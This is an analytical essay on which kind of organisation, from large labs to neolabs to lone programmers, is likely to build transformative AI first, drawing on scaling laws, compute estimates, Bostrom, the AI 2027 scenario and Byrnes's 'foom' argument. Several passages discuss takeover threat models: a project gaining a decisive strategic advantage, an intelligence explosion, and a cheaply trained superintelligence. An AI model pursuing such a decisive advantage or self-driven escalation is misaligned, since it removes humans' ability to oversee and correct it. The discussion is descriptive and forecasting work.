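# Who reaches transformative AI first: large projects, small teams and the spread of computing power

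## What it means to be first, and who is competing

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many organisations of very different sizes are trying to build it. The largest American companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres. Some younger laboratories have thirty or fifty people. A single programmer can rent a machine with eight AI chips by the hour and test an idea over a weekend.

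Suppose a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips, a laboratory of thirty people, and a programmer with a rented machine are all trying to build transformative AI. The programmer's chance of being first must be tiny, but there are a great many programmers, and their chances add up. It is quite possible that no single small contender is worth betting on, yet the chance that one of them wins is higher than most people would expect. This matters for policy because rules that bind only a handful of large companies would not cover such a winner.

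### Four senses of "first"

Being first can mean finding the key idea (if there is one), training the first system that uses it, deploying such a system widely enough to change anything, or keeping the lead afterward. Different groups may do each of these. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a far smaller company, built its GPT models on that design and released ChatGPT in 2022. Google had the idea and the chips but released a comparable product later.

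Finding an idea is the cheapest of the four, because researchers can often test one on a small scale. A team that succeeds may not want to go further. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory looking for ways to train AI with less data and compute, eventually plans to sell its technology to make AI cheaper for other companies to use (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). If its methods turned out to be what transformative AI still needed and a large project bought them, that project might well train the first transformative system.

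Deployment takes more computing power than many people expect. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and this took about half of its computing capacity in 2025, according to an estimate in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. A team of thirty that had trained a remarkable model would need many more chips, or a rich partner, before much of the world noticed.

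So far, leads in AI have shrunk. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning, agents) and finds that in each, one laboratory jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. By contrast, a project with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, could keep its lead for as long as it liked.

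### What a contender needs

Compute is the calculation used to train, test and run AI systems, and the word also covers the chips that supply it. Analysts often count it in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. Besides compute, a contender needs methods (the design of the model and the procedure for training it), data for the model to learn from, and talented people to improve both. Money helps a contender get all of these, but compute is easier to buy than a rival's secret method because chips can be rented. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. In the spring of 2026, much of the world's supply was still going to users other than the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier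 labs don't use most AI compute*, so a newcomer with enough money can get some.

The gains from more compute are fairly predictable. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Its average error at this task is called the training loss, so a lower loss is better. As researchers increase compute, data and model size together, the loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. A common form is L = E + A/C^b, where L is the loss, C is the compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are fitted to measurements. If b is 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the avoidable error, and another tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that loss predicts well how strong a model will be after pretraining, but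 doesn't account for the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Given the same methods and enough data, the contender with more chips can therefore count on having the better pretrained model.

However, methods improve over time. This algorithmic progress gives the same ability for less compute, and effective compute is compute multiplied by that gain. Suppose a large project has 1,000 units of compute, a small team has 1, and methods improve tenfold each year, with everybody adopting the improvements. After three years the small team has an effective compute of 1,000, which is where the large project began. By then the large project has 1,000,000, even if it has bought no more chips.

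Cheaper training lets more actors afford any given level of ability (the access effect) and gives every actor, including the richest, more ability for the same money (the performance effect). Shared progress lets the small team reach an earlier frontier, meaning the highest level of ability anyone had at that time, but it does not close the gap with the large project. To catch up, the team needs a private improvement, worth a factor of 1,000 in this example, that the large project does not find or copy in time.

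A ratio of a thousand to one is not far-fetched. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and a thousandth of that is about 1,700 chips, a respectable cluster for a laboratory of thirty. Against the programmer's eight chips the ratio is above 200,000. (Since about half of OpenAI's capacity was busy serving users, one could halve both figures for research alone. It hardly changes the picture.)

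The tenfold yearly gain is much less certain. It is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which counts better data as well as better algorithms and gives an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The small team would need ten years to reach the large project's starting point if the gain were twofold, and less than two years if it were fiftyfold. Epoch AI's older *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that, for pretraining alone, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate the small team would need between six and seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, lists this estimate alongside a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a measurement of about threefold.

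The example assumes that a better method helps everyone by the same factor, but the gain can depend on scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a very small scale, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. If that pattern is general, some of the progress benefits those who can already pay for large training runs the most.

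### The contenders

Lone individuals have better tools than they used to. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025) reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier models of a year earlier or less. (An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.) But companies with clusters still train these models, and a person who adapts one at home is building on someone else's training run. An individual's realistic hope is therefore to find the key idea, not to train the model from scratch.

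Teams with their first serious funding are one grade up. *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) reported that Noeri, which two Stanford professors founded to work on self-improving AI, launched in November 2026 with $110 million. That is a large sum in almost any other science, but OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or some $137 million a day, so Noeri's entire fund would cover less than one day of OpenAI's compute spending.

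The next group is the neolabs with a billion dollars or more. A neolab is a new research company, often founded by well-known researchers, that raises a lot of money before it has a product. The type began with Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever announced in June 2024. It raised $1 billion within four months and reached a valuation of $32 billion less than a year later, still without a public roadmap, according to *The Rise of the NeoLab*, from the investment firm Radical Ventures. Rosenberg and Kotite, partners at the firm, say researcher-led laboratories have raised more than $40 billion since 2024. Yann LeCun's company AMI raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

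Whether such companies count as small depends on what they are compared with. Discovery Loop, which the former Google engineer Jeff Dean founded with three colleagues in August 2026, has 43 people and a seed round of $1.2 billion, or about $28 million per person. Dean (2026) says in *Our Seed Round* that it already runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". Safe Superintelligence has about 50 people and has raised about $8 billion, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. If a company like this won the race, it would be odd to describe the result as a garage startup beating a large corporation.

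They are small next to the leaders, though. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects the best supplied of six neolabs to have 0.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Its median dates for their first frontier models run from April 2031 to June 2039, with a very wide range around each. These dates are a better measure of progress for some of the six than for others. LeCun does not believe that language models lead to human-level AI, and if AMI's approach succeeded, the success might not show up on a ranking of language models.

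Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu) and MiniMax, are harder to place because they are established companies with strong models but comparatively little compute. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Moonshot had a model that rivalled the best of Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. The gap varies by skill, and in October Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

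Five American developers have the most computing power. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges overlap, and Google may have been ahead of OpenAI. A developer can also lose its place in the leading group. S&P Global (2026) judged that nine of 14 companies that had been front-runners in generative AI two years earlier had stalled, using growth in valuation as an admittedly crude test.

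### The standing in December 2026

The highest-scoring public model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks first of 74 models with 65 points in Artificial Analysis' tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on its release in November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The order at the top depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was where Anthropic had been 93 days earlier, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight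 model, was where Anthropic had been 177 days earlier. The leading companies may have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, became known as a frontier model through leaks and expert assessment while it was still unreleased. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private, which would make the true lags longer.

### Where the question came from

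The question is much older than these companies. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. If the explosion is fast, a head start of a few months could become an enormous lead, so it matters who is likely to start ahead. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether a single project could outrun the rest of the world this way. A chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers how large the successful project would be and allows that it could be small. The book also notes, as KatjaGrace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7*, that authorities could watch a very large project fairly easily but would find it hard to trace a small one that its founders had meant to keep secret from the start.

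There are now three competing views about who will be first. The first is that the project with the most compute, money and talent will probably get there first, because these have produced the progress so far. The second is that some decisive idea is still missing, and a small team or even one person could find it and overtake everybody. The third is that nobody will get far ahead, because ideas, people and models spread too quickly.

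## The case that the best-funded project will be first

The argument for betting on the project with the most money has five premises:

1. The ability of AI systems rises predictably with compute.
2. Compute costs a great deal, and nobody can assemble a large amount of it in a hurry.
3. Researchers have to test ideas at large scale, so a rich project also learns sooner which ideas work.
4. A frontier system requires many different skills in one organisation.
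5. If someone else finds something important, the leader can copy it, hire the people who found it, or buy their company.

Someone can accept all five without thinking that rich companies have better ideas. If ideas are easy enough to copy, a small team could have the best one and still lose to a richer company that copies it.

### The bitter lesson

Much of the confidence in compute goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge by a wide margin. In chess, most researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech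 recognition, statistical methods that did far more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in the 1970s.

Sutton describes a pattern in these cases. Building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who scale up search and learning, the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation.

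Sutton's essay is about which methods to choose, although it is often quoted as if it meant that the richest laboratory wins. Sutton favors methods that scale well with computation because computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. It becomes available to everybody, so a small team that picked such a method and waited for chips to get cheaper would be following Sutton's advice.

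To conclude from the bitter lesson that the richest project will be first, one must also assume that waiting for compute to get cheaper is a losing strategy. This assumption has some support. Spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold in the deep learning era, according to Epoch AI, so by the time a waiting team can afford to match today's frontier, the frontier will probably have advanced.

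### How much of a lead compute buys

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies love pretraining because it is a very low-risk way to invest. A company that adds data and compute knows it will get something for its money, while researchers looking for a new idea may find nothing.

Training loss measures only part of a model's ability, but other uses of compute have improved models too. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that four things would keep driving AI progress through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to work on an answer, and the software that lets them act as agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that all four have continued to drive progress so far, and that his forecast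 of AI abilities by the end of 2026 was too modest.

Compute gives large projects a much bigger advantage over small teams than over one another. Under the scaling law L = E + A/C^b with b = 0.05, a thousand times the compute removes about 29% of the avoidable error. OpenAI had only about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, which by the same formula removes about 2%. Such a small advantage fits the standings in December 2026, when Anthropic has the highest-scoring public model although OpenAI and Google probably had more compute a year earlier. I would therefore read the first premise as support for the claim that one of the few richest projects will be first, but not that the richest will be.

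Frontier projects also need their money early. They have to pay for chips, memory, networking, electricity, cooling and repeated experiments, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that these costs favour firms that can reserve scarce capacity years in advance. A newcomer can rent chips, but FutureSearch's forecast for the neolabs suggests it can hardly do so on the scale of the leaders.

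Better methods don't necessarily close this gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Epoch AI argued that DeepSeek's main innovations should also work in the largest training runs and so make those runs more worthwhile, whereas many commentators had concluded that laboratories would need fewer chips. However, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, mostly helps followers.

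### Testing, skills and copying

The premise about testing is harder to judge. Patel asked Sutskever how Safe Superintelligence, if it had fifty ideas, would know which was the next transformer without the compute of a frontier laboratory. Sutskever replied that a truly different approach can be shown to work without the largest possible scale, though he granted that more compute helps in building the best system. The transformer suggests that both have a point. In Epoch AI's example, its advantage over an older design was already clear at a very small scale but grew with more compute, so a team with little compute would very likely have noticed the advantage but underestimated its size.

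A frontier laboratory needs people who can keep enormous clusters running, prepare data, design reinforcement learning tasks and serve the finished model to customers. Robin Hanson, whom KatjaGrace quotes, worked in AI research for nine years and never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. In most big systems, Hanson wrote, architecture matters much less than "getting lots of detail right". If so, an organisation with many specialists has an advantage that a single clever person can't match. But Hanson's experience predates deep learning. Nobody knows how small a team could do the job today, though Safe Superintelligence is trying with about fifty people.

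Copying matters most, because it protects the leader against surprises. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a guest section to KatjaGrace's summary, argues that a small group with a better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage outweighs its smaller size. Large groups therefore overtake it. The small group usually sells or leases its technology, because technology is more useful when more people use it. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A team could reach transformative AI first with a much smaller jump.

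The leader also has to learn of a rival's idea in time to copy it. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about why people learn from so little data, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. Even when a company can watch a rival closely, it may need many months to switch to the rival's approach, as Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence*. Copying works well against a small team that has to spend a year or two raising money and building a cluster, but badly if the new idea needs so little compute that the team can finish before anyone notices. Hiring also has limits, as Meta discovered when it tried to take the lead that way in 2025.

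### Bostrom on the size of the winning project

Bostrom's fifth chapter mostly sets out what determines who will be first, though it is sometimes read as a prediction. Some routes to superintelligence would need large projects. Copying a human brain into software, for example, would take many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. He is much less sure about AI, which might take a very large research programme or only a small group, and he doesn't rule out a lone hacker.

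A simple system would favour a small project, because building it would depend on getting a few basic principles right. A system with many parts that engineers must tune to work together, and then fill with knowledge by hand, would call for a larger team. A small project would also have a better chance if most of the earlier progress were public. As KatjaGrace summarises the point, a small team might then only have to combine or finish what others had published.

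Today's language models only partly fit these conditions. The basic design is fairly simple and Google published it, but training a frontier model is very expensive. A simple principle that works only with enormous amounts of compute favours large projects. Bostrom acknowledges this possibility in the preceding chapter, where he writes that the first AI to reach the human level might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers.

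Bostrom also distinguishes the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators, and its scientists answered to the American military and government. Bostrom expects governments to want to nationalise any project on their territory that seems close to superintelligence. So a small team could have the winning idea, and even build the system, without staying in charge of it.

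### Revenue buys more compute

The advantages of size may also compound. Marciniak describes a cycle in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives the company's computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, and its revenue as $2 billion, $6 billion and an expected $20 billion or more. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years.

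OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, takes this as a sign that more compute would have brought faster growth. She may be right, but the figures would look the same if customer numbers grew first and OpenAI then bought chips to serve them. Much of its capacity serves users, so some of the link between compute and revenue does not come from better models.

Anthropic is further along. Its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with an operating loss of only $693 million, according to press reports quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). In the third quarter alone its revenue was roughly $17 billion. Customers now cover nearly all of its costs, which isn't true of a neolab without a product.

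The cycle still depends on growth. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $800 billion, and The Register, which Tsai quotes, puts its compute commitments at nearly $1 trillion. Even the lower figure equals almost twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If customers stopped paying more for better models, the commitments would become a burden. In a similar episode, spending on computers grew to about 1% of American GDP by 2000, according to Epoch AI, and then fell after the dot-com crash.

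The cycle doesn't always favour whoever is already ahead. In early 2025 Anthropic earned far less than OpenAI, but it grew because customers wanted its models. A newcomer with a better product can enter the cycle if investors fund it for the first few years.

### One company pulling ahead: *AI 2027*

The best-known picture of where this could lead is a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds the largest data centres in the world. OpenBrain trains a model with 10^27 operations and prepares to train one with ten times as many. It concentrates on models that are good at AI research, and by early 2026 they make its methods improve 50% faster than they otherwise would. Better methods give better models, which speed up the research further, and during 2027 OpenBrain goes from automating its programmers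 to superintelligence. (The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.)

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo had co-written. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90% by August.

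The predictions about money and chips were close. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and compute grew roughly as fast as in the scenario. The largest single training run may be an exception. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February, though they were very unsure, was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released a year earlier. AI also sped up the companies' own research less than Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected.

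The scenario's most important prediction here is the size of the lead, which it overestimated. It has OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind in late 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. It also has the leading Chinese company about six months behind in 2026, whereas Raschka's estimate of the lag for Moonshot's best open-weight model this December is 93 days. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* made a similar error in predicting that open models would fade, which *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* counts as its clearest miss.

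Funding has grown roughly on the schedule predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, but it has not produced the expected lead. This counts against the idea that the biggest spender pulls away under present conditions. It is weaker evidence about the future, because OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, gains most of its lead in 2027, once AI does most of the research.

### Whether large projects think alike

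Sutskever's main complaint about the years of scaling is that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room". He says companies settled on one approach, until there were more companies than ideas. If he is right, the large projects are a less safe bet than their number suggests, because the five best-equipped American developers could all be relying on the same approach and would all fall short if it did.

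Suppose the current approach has a 70% chance of leading to transformative AI, in which case a large project wins. Suppose also that if it doesn't, a large project still has a 40% chance of finding the missing idea first or copying it in time. The probability that a large project wins is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 82%. Someone who trusts the current approach less, or thinks copying is harder, could get a much lower figure.

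Sutskever doubts that a hundred times more compute would transform everything. Progress since he said so has been faster than most forecasters expected, which is a point against him. By his own account, the large companies have also moved from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning, and may now use more compute for the latter. They seem able to change methods, at least when the new method makes good use of their chips.

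Size can also slow a project down. Bostrom mentions bureaucracy and the difficulty of keeping trade secrets, and Google was slow to turn the transformer into a product. Sutskever adds that large laboratories have to divide their compute among many products and lines of work. Patel had cited to him an estimate that a company like OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion Safe Superintelligence had raised by then. But if OpenAI split $5.5 billion evenly among twenty lines of work, each would get $275 million a year, while Safe Superintelligence could spend $750 million a year on a single idea for four years.

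A rich company can afford to back many ideas at once. With $5.5 billion a year, it could fund fifty teams, each with as much money as Noeri had at its launch. But the leading laboratories don't publish how they divide their research compute, so outsiders can't tell how many separate ideas they are backing. Many of the lines of work that Sutskever mentions seem to be different products and types of data, which would all suffer if the underlying approach were wrong.

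LeCun left Meta and Sutskever left OpenAI, and both started companies to pursue their own approaches. They may have wanted more control or a larger share of the profits, but two of the best-known researchers in the field evidently thought they could do this work better outside a large project.

Incentives also favor larger versions of existing methods. A manager with another billion dollars to spend can buy a fairly predictable improvement by scaling up, or fund ten teams that may all fail. A company that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for chips has a strong reason to prefer ideas that need a lot of them. If the missing idea would make most of those chips unnecessary, a large project may not look very hard for it, even though it could easily afford to.

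## The case that one idea from a small team could be enough

Some researchers think AI still lacks something basic, and that whoever finds it could overtake companies with a thousand times as many chips. In the scenario Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised, a small project writes a program slightly better than people at AI research, and this sets off the intelligence explosion that Good described. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critical forum post, describes this "foom" as a jump from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours. The project's size would hardly matter, because the program would do nearly all the work.

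According to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, the jump could come from software that makes far better use of the same chips, from much better chips, or from an entirely new way of making chips. A small team doesn't own a chip factory, so it would have to rely on software at first. Byrnes (2025) explains in *Foom & Doom 1* that Yudkowsky thinks there is plenty of room for improvement in software, because he considers human brains very inefficient and human institutions even more so.

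In August 2022, John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (#309) that the code for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds) would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, not millions. One person could conceivably write that much, he said, according to Transcript.lol's transcript. Carmack has also noted that a one-year-old child is plainly intelligent after seeing only about a billion frames of video, at thirty frames a second. This suggests that the right program would not need all the text on the internet.

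Carmack may be right that one person could write the code for AGI, but nobody yet knows what that code should be. A short program can still be very hard to find, and it can need a lot of compute to run. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Byrnes's post that the core of a modern language model would fit into a thirty-page guide, yet took many years of research to reach. Carmack's own company, Keen Technologies, was still some way from AGI in 2025. He was then presenting a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick, according to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025).

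### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, has set out the most detailed recent version of the case. Byrnes expects a sudden jump even if no program ever rewrites itself. His argument goes roughly like this:

- The human brain can do science and run companies, so a way of learning that leads to such abilities exists.
- This way of learning is simple enough for a small group to discover.
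- Today's language models don't use it, and scaling them up will not make up for that.
- Once someone has found it, reaching superintelligence will take few chips and little further research.

He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that works things out much better and faster than people in practically every field. He thinks such an AI would probably be very dangerous, and he hopes the people looking for the method keep failing until someone knows how to make it safe.

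#### What the brain proves

People all have more or less the same brain design, and they used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. Someone who wants to take up industrial design doesn't need a new kind of brain. Byrnes contrasts this with how he expects AI companies to teach a language model to run a restaurant. Unlike a human restaurant owner, they would collect emails and files from people who had run one, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in.

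One commenter objected that a brain achieves little without years of upbringing, and that there are no brilliant feral children. Byrnes replied that a suitable environment would be easy to provide, and that a simulated place to move around and stack blocks, plus free access to the internet, would probably be enough. He also noted that the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language had grown up without a grammatical language.

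The sign language is good evidence that brains do more than imitate. But it took a very large number of people thousands of years to get from language to science. The brain therefore shows that it's possible to learn what humanity already knows from fairly little data and then add to it, but not that a single brain could get far by itself.

#### Whether the method is simple

Byrnes thinks the important part is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and in his view it starts out almost random and learns nearly everything. The instructions for building it have to fit into the genome, which is small; one commenter put the part that codes for the brain at about a megabyte. Much of the brain's remaining complexity wouldn't matter for AI, such as the circuit that controls which muscles contract during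 vomiting.

Evolution may be a problem for this part of the argument. It works in small steps, most of which have to be useful on their own, so the brain's way of learning probably contains several separate inventions. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the genome has room for twenty. Researchers might find them one at a time over many years, with each one making AI a little better and everyone able to see the progress.

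Byrnes answered that an incomplete version would do nothing that language models can't already do better and more cheaply, so few people would care about it until it was almost finished. Another commenter compared this with copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may get no motion until the last piece is in place. These replies give reasons why a breakthrough could surprise outsiders, but they don't show that the last pieces would be easy to find.

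#### Whether language models already have it

Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating text. A model tends to write what it has seen people write in the same context, whereas a person who hears something puzzling is more likely to ask what it means. Imitation makes a model useful quickly, but Byrnes thinks it naturally limits the model to what people already know.

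Others suspect that the cortex and the transformer do much the same thing, building a model of the world by predicting it. One commenter with this view cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning researchers have already worked out much of how the cortex works. The commenter also noted that several newer designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Someone else replied that these designs may all share a weakness because they share a general approach.

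Much of Byrnes's conclusion depends on his belief that language models will fall short. He doesn't try to prove this belief, admits he could be wrong, and encourages others to plan for the opposite case.

#### How many chips it would take

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train an AI of human ability from scratch. He puts the compute at less than a thousandth of what companies used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained around then, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so the programmer with eight rented chips would need about ten weeks. That would cost around $13,000 at the price a commenter on Byrnes's post gave in 2025 ($200,000 for 3 × 10^23 operations).

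A gaming card may not have enough memory. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing them at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 3,000 good gaming cards. The commenter who made this calculation also tried much more favorable assumptions, with a hundredth as many connections and a quarter of a byte for each. That still came to 250 gigabytes, while the best gaming card has 32. The programmer's rented machine, with eight H100s, has 640 gigabytes, so it could hold the model under the more favorable assumptions, though training needs extra memory.

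Greenblatt's objection is more serious. The first version of a new method is usually bad, and he expects the first brain-like AI to be bad too. It might need, say, a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. People would get it working first on a very large cluster, and only later on a small one. By the time a gaming card was enough, someone with a big cluster would have been using the method for more than a year to automate large parts of AI research.

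The commenter who gave the price also assumed that a human lifetime takes roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. A thousand lifetimes would then cost about $200 million at 2025 prices, and perhaps $30 million by 2030 if compute gets cheaper as fast as the commenter expects. The programmer could not afford that, but a neolab with a billion dollars could, several times over. So even if Greenblatt is right about the first version, a fairly small company could still get there first, as long as a larger one didn't learn of the method in time.

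#### How much research would remain

Byrnes expects that once the new method first looks important, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of work. He counts millions of person-years for the same step in the AI 2027 scenario. His favourite comparison is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a good human player takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes very little more. An AI that learns this way can't reach the human level by copying people, so anything that would stop it above that level would probably have stopped it earlier.

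It could also have more neurons than a person, run faster and make copies of itself. If developers got stuck, they could look up the details in about 100,000 papers on the brain. He estimates that the whole process would take at most two years, and thinks it could happen within a single training run.

Greenblatt estimated that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human level to one far above the best players. A company with a large cluster can easily provide that. A team that reached the skilled human level with ten chips would need 300 to 3,000 chips, or would have to run its ten chips 30 to 300 times longer. Go also suits this sort of learning unusually well, since a program can play millions of games at no risk and every game has a clear result. An AI learning medicine would get results much more slowly, because patients take time to recover.

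Greenblatt estimated about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a better-equipped group has built powerful AI. This is a much narrower event than a small team being first, since it excludes, for example, a laboratory with 1,700 chips that needed a year. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a team of any size makes a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress.

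### "Someone would already have found it"

Byrnes considers an objection he associates with Paul Christiano. A simple method vastly better than today's would be worth a fortune, and tens of thousands of clever people are looking for such methods, so if one existed, somebody would surely have found it by now, or at least enough of it to make money. Byrnes accepts part of this objection. He says very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that people could have made many years earlier.

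Still, he has examples of simple inventions that people overlooked for decades. Travellers carried their suitcases for a long time before wheeled ones sold widely, and the "torpedo" baseball bat, whose thickest part is closer to the hands, became famous only in 2025. But hardly anyone was searching for a better suitcase, and no company's future depended on one.

Bitcoin is a somewhat closer parallel, since its unknown inventor mostly combined existing tools in a new way. So is the work of Judea Pearl and others on causal inference, which replaced decades of confusion in statistics with a fairly simple framework. Neither faced competition on the scale of today's AI research.

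Of Byrnes's examples, the nuclear chain reaction comes closest to transformative AI in importance, though he lists it with some hesitation. Physicists couldn't have achieved it much earlier, because they first had to understand the atomic nucleus. Byrnes answers that AI may also need some missing piece of understanding. Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, practically alone, but a large government programme produced the first artificial one, in Chicago in 1942. Byrnes expects AI to differ from this precedent mainly because he thinks the new method will be so cheap that a lone discoverer could also build it.

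Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it, even though a proof would bring a $1 million prize and lasting fame. He granted that it might already have been proved if companies had spent billions of dollars on it. He also thought the proof might turn out to be simple, as many proofs do in hindsight.

Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem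 in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but gave up after more than 250,000 pages.

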